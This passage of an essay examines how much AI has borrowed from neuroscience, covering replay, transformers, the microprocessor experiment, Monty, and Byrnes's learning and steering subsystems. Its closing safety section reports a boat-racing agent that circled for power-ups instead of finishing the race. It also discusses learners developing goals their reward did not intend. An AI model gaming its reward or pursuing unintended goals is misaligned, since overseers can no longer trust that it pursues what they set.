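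Zador and colleagues write that insights into "animal behavior and neural activity during learning" directly inspired reinforcement learning. There is good evidence that animal behaviour did, but researchers can study conditioning by watching when a dog salivates, without measuring anything in its brain. Temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, is therefore evidence that engineers can learn from psychology, but not that recordings of neurons narrowed their search, because the decisive recordings came after the method was developed.

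It is a better example of the confirmation that Hassabis and colleagues described. An engineer who doubted reinforcement learning in 1997 could be reassured by the discovery that evolution seemed to have produced something similar. But Tesauro's program was at least as good a reason for confidence, because it showed what the method could do on a computer.

### Experience replay and the transformer

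DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games, which became famous in 2015, used a technique called experience replay. Consecutive moments in a game are similar, and a network that trains on a long run of similar examples tends to lose what it learned earlier. The program therefore stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, so each training step mixed many different moments.

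A rat's brain seems to do something similar to experience replay. Neurons in its hippocampus fire in a certain order as the rat runs through a maze, then fire again in a similar order while it sleeps. Hassabis and colleagues said that theories of how the hippocampus works with the brain's other memory systems had directly inspired the technique.

The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin was already using experience replay in 1992 to let a learner get more out of each experience, before the best-known early recordings of replay in sleeping rats came out in 1994. Theories that the hippocampus stores memories temporarily and later passes them on are older than both, and they may well have influenced DeepMind. But an engineer has an obvious reason to reuse data that took a long time to collect, whether or not rats do the same. The technique also didn't give the machine an animal's flexibility. Zador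 and colleagues point out that programs of this kind could fail catastrophically if someone changed a few pixels of the game.

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, owes even less to the brain. Its central operation is called attention, and both Stanford HAI and Zador and colleagues count attention in artificial networks as a borrowing from neuroscience or psychology, although Zador and colleagues call the inspiration loose. For each word in a text, a transformer calculates a list of numbers called a query. It also calculates a list called a key for every word that this word may draw on. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score. If qᵢ is the query of word i and kⱼ is the key of word j, then, leaving out a scaling factor, the weight that word i gives to word j is

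wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

The weights for each word add up to 1, and the network uses them to average information from the other words. In "the cat slept because it was tired", for example, the network can take most of the information for "it" from "cat".

Human attention and a transformer's attention have little in common except that both give some information more weight than the rest. People attend to a few things because they can't process everything at once, whereas a transformer can process a 1,000-word text all at once, calculating as many as a million attention weights in parallel.

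Zador, in his interview with Middlebrooks, calls transformers "almost a counter-example" to the successes of NeuroAI. He thinks they succeeded because they suit graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and feed their own activity back into themselves. Recurrent networks are in one respect more like the brain, which is full of such loops. But they can't process the tenth word until they have finished the ninth, so most of a graphics processor would sit idle.

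Zador and colleagues think that engineers may be missing something by ignoring recurrence, which brains use to handle sequences on very little energy. They may be right, but a neuron is slow, uses little energy and has thousands of connections, whereas a chip is fast and uses much of its time and energy moving data. A principle that works well on one may therefore work poorly on the other. The transformer succeeded partly by dropping recurrence, even though every brain has it.

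### Jonas and Kording's microprocessor

Engineers can't borrow more design principles from the brain until neuroscientists find them. Many neuroscientists have hoped that bigger datasets and better software would be enough. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on a chip that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I computer used this chip, and an early Atari games console used an almost identical one.

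Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome. They simulated the chip running ten seconds each of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and recorded what every transistor did. Then they analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

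A good answer would have resembled the explanation of the chip that electrical engineering students learn, but none of the methods produced anything like it. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds consists of simpler adders for single digits, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

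Jonas and Kording imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, and the rest made no difference. The transistors that only one game needed do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that the other two happened not to need while starting. A careless researcher might conclude that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

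Next they looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as Hubel and Wiesel had looked for neurons that responded most to certain edges. They found a few whose activity depended strongly on brightness, but those they examined had no direct role in setting it. When they averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip, they saw rhythms that looked like brain waves. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed almost nothing about it.

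Some results were correct but incomplete. One method tests whether earlier activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Both are real parts of the design, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

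The experiment draws on an older joke. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) recalls that a biologist had asked about a decade earlier whether a biologist could fix a radio. In the joke, an engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each and see whether they made a peculiar buzzing noise.

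Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want about the chip, so a lack of data can't explain the failure. They thought three other things would have helped. Someone with a theory that the chip contains adders could have looked for them. An experimenter who could make the chip repeat a single operation would have got clearer results from disabling transistors. Better software might have searched for the hierarchy of parts within parts. But Jonas and Kording warned against applying the result too directly to brains, and they had recorded the chip only during the start of three games, with no one playing.

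In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Sejnowski calls the whole comparison "provocative, but misleading". He points out that a brain has spare circuits that can take over when others fail, that it behaves less predictably than a chip, and that evolution has made it highly specialised. He also says that in a brain "the software is the hardware".

Sejnowski's best argument is the remark about software. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the console's memory, outside the processor, so no transistor in the processor could be specialised for that game. A brain stores what it has learned in its own connections, so it can contain neurons that are specialised for faces. What a neuron responds to may therefore reveal more about its function than what a transistor responds to. But the spare circuits don't help his case, because if other neurons can take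 over from a damaged one, damaging it reveals even less about what it did.

Other neuroscientists were more sympathetic. Zador told Science News that most thoughtful people in the field already believed the experiment's point but hadn't said it aloud. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute thought the experiment was a lesson in humility, though he still expected that many years of hard work would lead to an understanding of the brain.

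*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines successful reverse engineering as producing a summary of a computation that is both faithful and short. A complete simulation of a chip is faithful but about as complicated as the chip itself, so it doesn't meet this definition. The standard is sensible for finding design principles, because a principle has to be simple enough to use in a different machine.

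Someone who only wants to copy a brain can ignore the second requirement. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip ran its games without anyone needing to rediscover how it worked, because the map of its connections was complete and the behaviour of a single transistor was known. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against extracting principles from data than against copying.

Even so, Hubel and Wiesel gave engineers a useful idea by measuring the preferences of single neurons, the kind of method that misled Jonas and Kording. But Fukushima and LeCun tested the idea by building networks. An engineer who borrows a bad idea soon sees the network perform badly, whereas a neuroscientist who misinterprets a neuron may not find out for decades. Engineers can therefore use hints from neuroscience that fall far short of understanding, as long as they can test them easily.

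### Why trained networks come to resemble the visual cortex

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues showed the same images to artificial networks and monkeys, and compared the networks with neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the neuron's responses to some of the images, then tested whether the same sum predicted its responses to the others.

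Researchers tried many convolutional networks and found that those better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting how neurons respond. They then built a network that was especially good at recognising objects, without using recordings of neurons to train it. Its top layer best predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the brain's processing of objects, and a middle layer best predicted responses at an earlier stage. Stanford HAI mentions similar successes in modelling the retina and the parts of the cortex that deal with hearing, movement and planning.

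Gradient descent found the features that matched because they were useful for recognising objects, and evolution and a monkey's own learning had apparently found similar ones. Nobody copied these features from the brain, so the results don't count as a success for copying it. Sharks and dolphins likewise evolved similar shapes separately, because there are only so many good ways to move quickly through water. If a hard task has few good solutions, an engineer working on it will probably arrive at something like the brain's solution without looking at a brain.

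The two solutions weren't completely independent, because the networks' layered arrangement came from Hubel and Wiesel's work. That may explain some of the resemblance, but it can't explain all of it, because all the networks had this kind of arrangement and the ones that were better at the task still matched the brain better.

The degree of resemblance depends on how it is measured. A weighted sum is an easy test to pass, because a sum of many units can predict a neuron even if no single unit behaves like it. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model would have to match a brain's behaviour and internal activity as closely as one individual matches another. If one monkey's neurons predicted 80 per cent of the variation in another's and a network predicted 60 per cent, the network would fail,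 even if it did much better than every earlier model.

Artificial networks also behave differently from people. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that these networks tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. Two systems can therefore have similar activity by one measure and still use different information.

All this makes brain data less useful to engineers. If training on a task produces brainlike features anyway, measuring those features in a brain beforehand saves little work. The measurements are most useful for abilities that engineers don't yet know how to train.

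### What the NeuroAI programme still hopes to find

Zador and colleagues think that people share most such abilities with other animals. They propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Engineers would start with worms, then move on to flies, fish, rodents and finally primates.

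Like Brooks, they expect human intelligence to be a fairly small step after that. The success of language models is evidence against this, but the test would still be a good measure of progress in robotics, whatever it shows about reasoning.

The other main hope is that design principles from the brain will make AI more efficient. According to Zador and colleagues, training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The same energy would power a brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers can copy a trained model and let millions of people use it. Stanford HAI makes a similar comparison for practice. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself before it defeated an earlier version that had beaten one of the best human players. A person would have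 to finish about 450 games a day for 30 years to play that many.

These figures show that learning with far less energy and practice is possible, but not which features of the brain are responsible. Stanford HAI suggests several candidates, including the brain's division into specialised parts and the complicated chemistry inside each synapse. The essay also predicted in 2018 that training networks from random weights was probably not a feasible way to reach more general, humanlike intelligence. Language models start from random weights, and their success has since made that prediction look doubtful.

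Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They found it very difficult to predict which properties of the brain are critical. A detailed simulation of everything is probably many years away, but copying only the brain's goals or algorithms may leave out a detail that matters. They recommend working at all of Marr's levels at once. That is reasonable advice for research funders, but neuroscience was supposed to help engineers by narrowing their options, and working at every level gives up much of that benefit.

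### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project in California takes its design principles from a theory by Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld computer company Palm. The neocortex seems to consist of many similar units called cortical columns. Hawkins thinks that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking where its own small sensor is on the object, much as a person might explore a mug in the dark with one fingertip. In his theory, the columns then compare their conclusions and vote, so a brain works like thousands of small brains.

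*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) sets out the design of a machine based on this theory, with learning modules in place of columns. The first version is a program called Monty. It recognises an object in the following way:

1. It looks at a tiny patch of the surface and measures the patch's position, colour and curvature and the direction it faces.
2. It lists hypotheses, each of which consists of an object, a place on that object and an orientation. For example, the patch might be on the rim of a mug that is lying on its side.
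3. It moves its sensor and works out where each hypothesis says the sensor should now be.
4. It compares what it senses with what it has stored for that place, and adjusts the evidence for the hypothesis. A mismatch in shape counts against a hypothesis, but a mismatch in colour doesn't.
5. It stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others.

Monty can also choose where to look. If it can't distinguish a mug from a soup can, it moves to where the two differ most, the handle. When several modules look at different patches of an object, they share hypotheses and need fewer movements to identify it.

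Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects after it had seen each one from 14 angles.

| Condition | Objects recognised | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Same angles as in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Errors added to the measurements | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles and added errors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

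The last row shows that Monty relies heavily on shape, as people do. Even people would find many of the objects hard to tell apart if they were all the same colour.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, keeping Monty's sensor in one place to make the comparison fairer. After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about 50 per cent of them. A transformer trained from random weights recognised about 30 per cent, even after 75 passes over the same images. Random guessing would score 1.3 per cent. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs recognised objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at estimating their orientation. When the objects were introduced one at a time, the transformer forgot earlier ones as it learned new ones, while Monty forgot very little. Monty's training also took about 528 million times fewer operations than the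 pretrained transformer's.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because it includes all the computation for training on the 14 million photographs, which cover more than 21,000 categories. Engineers do that training only once and can then use the network for many other purposes, whereas Monty has learned only 77 objects. Monty remembers well because it stores a separate model of each object, so learning about a fork can't damage its model of a mug. However, each new object increases the computation needed for recognition. Engineers could reduce the transformer's forgetting by replaying old examples, but the test didn't allow this.

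Monty's designers also built in a lot of knowledge, including formulas for curvature and for rotation in three dimensions. The simulator gives it accurate distances, and each object appears alone and doesn't move. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that robots have long used similar methods to work out where they are on a map, by keeping many hypotheses and updating them after each movement. An engineer who knew those methods might have built much of Monty without knowing about cortical columns.

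The Thousand Brains Project's public claims have been bolder than its research. Its forum post *Major Milestone Alert* announced that Monty outperforms vision transformers and is "eight orders of magnitude more efficient". But Leadholm and colleagues wrote that their main purpose was not to show that Monty is better than all other learning systems. They tested only object perception, and Monty couldn't yet deal with things that move by themselves or plan actions that change its surroundings. The theory holds that people also use columns in this way to think about mathematics and society, but the experiments provide no evidence about that.

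The next step is compositional models, which represent a complicated object as an arrangement of simpler ones. In *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), a recorded January meeting, the Thousand Brains Project team discussed whether to publish a paper on these models or spend the time developing Monty further. A more informative experiment would compare Monty with a program that has the same sensors and built-in geometry but takes its methods entirely from robotics. If that program did equally well, the theory of cortical columns would deserve little credit for Monty's results.

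## Which parts a designer must copy: learning rule, rewards or wiring

An engineer who copies only part of the brain has to decide which part. The brain's abilities might come mainly from its learning rule, from the rewards that determine what it learns, or from wiring present before learning starts. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks people will write the learning rule themselves, choose their own rewards and leave most of the rest to training. Marblestone, who has done much to publicise Byrnes's theory, thinks AI researchers have neglected the rewards.

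### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, was answering people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly a person's range of abilities, to come about as the human brain did. They expect gradient descent or another automatic search to play the part of natural selection, and the trained network to play the part of the brain. Byrnes defines this analogy by three claims:

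1. People write an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work. People may look at the result without knowing how it works or why it learns anything.
3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. It can answer a hard question while the outer algorithm is switched off, just as a person can answer one without waiting for better descendants.

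Byrnes predicts that the three claims won't all be true of the first AGI, though two of them may be. For example, a program might choose the number of layers and the step size for a learning rule that people wrote. The second claim would then be false, because people would have done most of the design. Or the machine might keep learning for as long as people use it, which would make the third claim false. He thinks this is likely, because people learn that way, and someone who stopped learning would struggle even to follow a conversation.

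He prefers to compare the genome to source code. For a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the genome corresponds to the code that trains and runs the player. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's thinking to the trained player's moves. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers who write the code. Researchers and companies do copy code that works and abandon the rest, which one commenter compared to evolution, but like Turing's experimenter, they can also work out why a program fails and fix it.

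Byrnes supports his prediction with two arguments from past engineering. First, people have imitated nature by designing things, not by evolving them. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, built something and kept improving it, instead of breeding generations of simulated bodies and keeping the best fliers. Second, people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, including convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning. Even AlphaStar, which combined many learning methods, left at most a few adjustable numbers to automatic search.

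A commenter objected that AI is unlike other engineering because it already depends on enormous automatic searches. Byrnes largely agreed, conceding that roboticists might never think of evolving a flapping wing even if that were the best method, whereas AI researchers probably would. The history of learning algorithms is better evidence because it is about AI, but for most of that history computers were too slow to test many algorithms automatically.

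### Why learning rules suit human design

Byrnes thinks automatic search is best for finding algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier that recognises trucks, which people train by gradient descent, meets both conditions. It can run thousands of times a second, and it has to handle all the shapes and colours that trucks come in. A learning rule, which people might also try to find by search, meets neither condition. Researchers may have to run one for weeks on a supercomputer to see how well it works, and it relies on a few general principles, such as that things often consist of other things.

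Some arithmetic shows how little a slow search can find out. Suppose that each learning rule needs a month to show what it can do, and that engineers test 1,000 at a time and keep the best. Learning which of the 1,000 won gives them at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Ten years of this would give

120 rounds × 10 bits = 1,200 bits,

about as much information as 150 characters of text. That could be enough to adjust a learning rule that people had designed, but not to produce a long and complicated one from nothing.

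However, Byrnes says that learning rules are simple, and a simple rule might fit into 1,200 bits. A rule simple enough for people to write is also easier for a search to find. Engineers can speed up the search by testing candidates on small networks for minutes instead of months. His argument is therefore strongest against a search for something intricate, and he concedes that a few more automatic searches might be enough to produce AGI.

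Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by search to run slowly. If the search works within a network that mostly multiplies matrices, for example, the algorithm can only sort a list by multiplying matrices. He thinks this could make it orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. A commenter, who like Byrnes had not measured the slowdown, expected it to be much less than tenfold because engineers can choose a network whose operations suit the chip.

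### The objection from GPT-3

Several commenters thought GPT-3 was already a counterexample. It could read a 1,000-word article and answer questions about it, or pick up a new task from a few examples, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent had produced this ability to learn while training the network to predict text, without anyone programming it in.

In an addition to his post, Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 "sorta 'learns' things" in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones, and that an automatic search had produced this ability. But he doubted that this was the right kind of learning for AGI, because what GPT-3 picks up from an article exists only in the temporary activity of its units. He compared it to how someone who has never seen a banana hat can understand the idea at once by combining what they know about bananas and hats. But he said nobody can learn linear algebra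 without changing their synapses, because it has too many new ideas that build on each other.

The commenter debating Byrnes suggested giving a machine an external memory to read and write, much as a student takes notes. Byrnes replied that a bicycle mechanic knows thousands of connected facts, which come to mind when needed, while notes become harder to use as they pile up. That worry is reasonable, but a machine might learn to organise its notes. Newer language models can also take in whole books at once, so the limited space Byrnes mentioned in GPT-3 is much less of a problem.

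GPT-3 is also good evidence for part of his case, that people can write an outer algorithm that works. People wrote its learning rule and its very simple loss function, and these were enough to give it a great deal of common sense. But GPT-3 counts against his expectation that a search won't also produce an inner algorithm that learns usefully.

Another commenter agreed that attempts to make machines discover their own ways of learning had progressed slowly, but took this as evidence that the fully automatic approach might take 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, not that it would fail. By the earlier estimates, 10³³ is about two million times the computation used to train Grok 4, but only a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total for evolution.

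### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes's theory of the brain explains why he thinks a designer can leave so much of it out. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He thinks its learning rule and layout are inborn but its connection strengths start out random, so its first outputs are useless.

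The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are mostly inborn. Some run reflexes, and others send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's cortex and a person's learn in much the same way, but the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and the person gets one for gaining status.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Mice innately flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means that a bird is attacking. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, it can't trigger this response, because the genome can't specify which of its neurons will come to respond to such shapes. The superior colliculus, a separate visual area in the brainstem, detects them instead.

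### How a flinch becomes a fear of spiders

This creates a problem for inborn rewards. People feel fear when someone tells them that there is a spider on their back, and shame when they make a mistake in front of a colleague. The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague and can't understand a sentence about spiders. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone explains how Byrnes thinks the brain attaches inborn reactions to learned concepts:

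1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. The steering subsystem detects it with its own simple senses, and the person flinches.
2. Neurons in the hypothalamus become active during the flinch. This may also act as a negative reward, but only for situations very like that one.
3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever was happening up to a few seconds earlier. Each real flinch shows whether the prediction was right.
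4. These neurons receive signals from the cortex, which has learned concepts such as "spider". Signals that help to predict the flinch gain influence, and the others lose it.
5. Later, someone says "There's a spider on your back." The cortex's neurons for "spider" become active, the predictor expects a flinch, and the steering subsystem reacts although there is no spider to see.

A very simple learning rule could do the fourth step. Let x be 1 when a concept is active and 0 otherwise, let w be the concept's influence on the predictor, and let p be the sum of w × x over all concepts. If f is 1 when a flinch follows and 0 when it doesn't, each influence changes by

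w ← w + ¼(f − p)x.

Suppose someone sees a spider in the bathroom and flinches. The influences of "spider" and "bathroom" both start at 0 and rise to 0.25. On the next visit there is no spider and no flinch, so "bathroom" falls to about 0.19 while "spider" stays at 0.25. If the two kinds of visit keep alternating, "spider" approaches 1 and "bathroom" approaches 0. The genome has to supply the flinch and the learning rule, but not the idea of a spider.

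Byrnes calls such predictors Thought Assessors. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone writes that Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of them, for reactions such as laughing, crying and getting goosebumps.

### Marblestone on loss functions

Marblestone thinks much of evolution's work went into these training signals. AI researchers like mathematically simple loss functions, such as one that scores predictions of the next word. He suspects the brain has many specific ones, which train different areas and switch on at different ages. Together they would act as a curriculum and might explain how people learn so much from so little data.

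A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows how such a curriculum could build a sophisticated ability from crude signals. They gave the program an inborn detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the program could use the detector to learn what hands look like. It could then learn to tell which way a person is looking, based on the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. A child who can follow a parent's gaze can pay attention to the same thing as the parent, which helps with imitation.

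Song learning in birds suggests that real rewards can be just as elaborate. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these signals. The reward therefore depends on both what the bird has learned and the situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. Fruit flies provide simpler evidence that a brain can have many training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different part of the fly's main learning centre.

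These examples make it plausible that brains use many specific rewards. They don't show that a machine needs such rewards too, or that the rewards are the main reason people learn from so little data, and Marblestone calls his view a hunch.

### Rewired ferrets and the uniform cortex

Byrnes's division of the brain fits well with cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that the whole neocortex is built from much the same general-purpose parts. *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes these parts as modules for processing data, and Hawkins's columns are one version of them. If the hypothesis is true, an area of cortex handles vision because signals from the eyes reach it, not because it has special circuits for seeing.

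Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this by redirecting visual signals in newborn ferrets. The researchers destroyed the normal route for sound on one side of the brain, along with some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes. Some of those fibres then grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, and it passed their signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets had grown up, many neurons in their auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

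The ferrets could also use these signals to see. The researchers taught them to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, showing the light only to the normal side of the brain. When a light later reached only the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light. But their eyesight on the rewired side was poorer than normal, and the neurons there were arranged less neatly by preferred angle than in a normal visual cortex.

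The experiment strongly supports the claim that different areas of cortex share a learning rule, since an area that normally processes sound had learned to process sight. The poorer eyesight could come from inborn differences between the areas, or from the abnormal route the signals took. Because both areas normally process sensory signals, the result is much weaker evidence about the areas people use for planning or language.

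Cortical uniformity can also be a matter of degree. In *A lightly-edited email conversation* (2016), Marblestone suspected that the brain's computations would fit on a list of reasonable length, and thought it would be even better to ask how many kinds of learning rule there are. An engineer could cope with five learning rules almost as easily as with one, but not with a different rule for every patch of cortex.

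In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes also argues from evidence about newborns and from pattern separation, which makes similar signals more distinct before another area receives them. If the brain does this by mixing the signals at random, the receiving area can't have inborn connections that suit their meaning, so it has to learn what they mean. But Byrnes presents the random mixing only as a possibility.

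### Where the different cell types are

Recent surveys of the mouse brain provide a separate test. Researchers sorted millions of cells into types by measuring which genes were active in each one. They found the greatest variety deep in the brain, especially in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region, and one had estimated that it might contain 1,000 types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reports that different areas of cortex mostly repeat the same types, whereas most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

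One would expect this if the cortex learns its circuits and the steering subsystem inherits them. The genome can build a learning network by repeating a few types of cell, much as a programmer adds layers to a network by changing a number. But an inborn reflex needs one particular kind of neuron to connect to another without learning. Marblestone thinks this probably requires different molecules on their surfaces, and so different cell types.

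But a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, for which the brainstem must control dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway. A machine doesn't need to swallow or breathe. If most of the variety in cell types serves such purposes, it is weak evidence of how many rewards the brain has. They do have some more direct evidence, since stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state like loneliness. But nobody knows what fraction of the cell types produce training signals.

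Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their idea of the two subsystems, so their paper isn't an independent endorsement of the theory. It also hasn't been peer reviewed. The surveys are much stronger evidence than this interpretation of them.

### What would count against the division

Several discoveries could show that Byrnes is wrong, such as finding that a newborn's cortex already contains detailed knowledge or produces useful behaviour that it hasn't learned. Zador's young rats, which form maps of a new place when they first leave the nest, look like a problem because the maps are in the hippocampus, part of the learning subsystem. Byrnes could reply that a learning rule can be inborn even if everything it learns is new. Marblestone mentions inborn circuits that track which way the head is pointing and send signals to the hippocampus, and he would count these as part of the steering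 subsystem.

That may be the right explanation, but it shows how the theory could become impossible to refute. If researchers reclassify a circuit as part of the steering subsystem whenever it turns out to be inborn, the learning subsystem will learn from scratch by definition. A fair test would first use anatomy to set the boundary between the two subsystems, then look for inborn knowledge in the learning subsystem.

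The theory of Thought Assessors makes more specific predictions. Suppose researchers blocked the neurons that signal a flinch while an animal repeatedly heard a tone just before something rushed at it. With no flinch signal to learn from, the predictor shouldn't connect the tone with flinching. If the animal flinched at the tone once the neurons were working again, it must have learned the connection in some other way. Marblestone admits that the theory is "far from validated in its details" and expects it to be hard to test without better maps of the brain.

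### How much a designer would have to copy

If Byrnes is right about the cortex, an engineer needs to copy very little of its detailed wiring, because learning produces most of it. Some of the layout must still be inborn, including which areas connect to each other. One commenter, who expected training to arrange the parts of a network without human help, pointed out that most human brains have hundreds of distinct regions. Byrnes guessed that specifying their connections and settings might take hundreds or a few thousand bits, but not millions. Engineers could copy some of this information from anatomy and find the rest by trial and error.

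The learning rule could also be short, but nobody knows what it is. Marblestone doesn't know whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, or even what it learns to predict. He is drawn to the idea that each area can predict any missing part of its input from the rest, whereas a standard language model trains only on predicting what comes next. Engineers may not need the brain's rule, though, since backpropagation already works well and didn't come from neuroscience.

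The rewards could be the largest part of the inherited design, and Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem, which produces them, as "still largely unmapped". If a machine needed most of these rewards, engineers would have to recover thousands of special cases from the part of the brain that neuroscientists understand least. Marblestone wants to map the whole human steering subsystem and compare the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He hopes that new methods will cut the cost of a mouse connectome to $10–30 million. By his rough figure, a human brain is 1,000 times bigger, so its connectome would cost $10–30 billion. The steering subsystem takes up less than a tenth of the brain, so mapping it might cost $1–3 billion. He says the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of the first mouse connectome at several billion dollars. At that price, mapping the human steering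 subsystem would cost several hundred billion dollars.

But Byrnes thinks intelligence depends on only a few of these rewards. One is probably curiosity, which has helped programs learn video games where points are rare. Another may be an urge to pay attention to people and language, since a curious machine might otherwise spend its time finding patterns in clouds. He thinks a machine may need both only early in its training. A machine could be competent without hunger, disgust or affection. As evidence, he points to people who lack some of the usual social instincts but still understand the world well.

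Comparisons between animals also suggest that the learning subsystem matters more for intelligence. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 77 per cent in some parrots, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. These figures don't prove that the extra volume causes the intelligence, but it would be surprising if intelligence depended mainly on a larger set of rewards.

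Marblestone similarly conceded to Patel that the drives needed for capability are probably "pretty minimal", and that language models have learned language without a drive to make eye contact. This weakens the case for copying rewards to build an intelligent machine. Specific rewards may still explain why a child needs far fewer words than a language model does, but engineers with plenty of text can manage without that advantage. Like Byrnes, Marblestone thinks the main reason to study the steering subsystem is to learn how to give machines good motives.

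### Different safety problems

Byrnes says he has no idea whether AGI would be easier to make safe if people designed the learning rule or if a search found it, but he thinks the safety problems would be different. A search like evolution could produce a learning rule and a reward function tangled together in a network that nobody understands. People might not know what the reward function rewarded, or even that the network contained one.

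If people write the reward function, they can at least read it, but they may still choose a bad one. Byrnes expects them to start with whatever is easy to write and adjust it by trial and error. Chen and Macosko mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, because circling earned a higher score.

A sensible reward function may not be enough either, because the learner can end up with different goals. Evolution selected brains for reproduction, for example, but people don't simply try to leave as many descendants as possible. Byrnes is more worried about a similar mismatch within the brain, where the steering subsystem trains the cortex but the cortex may develop other goals. He also expects programmers to leave out the instincts behind guilt and sympathy, because a machine can be highly capable without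 them, unless someone works out how these instincts function and persuades programmers to include them.

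## Using evolutionary search on parts that people have designed

Byrnes expects people to write the learning rule of the first AGI. Other researchers want an evolutionary search to find it, and perhaps also the network's structure and the tasks the network learns from. They plan to start with networks, simulators and programming languages that people have designed and let the search vary some part of them, rather than simulate natural history.

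### Why some researchers want to evolve brains

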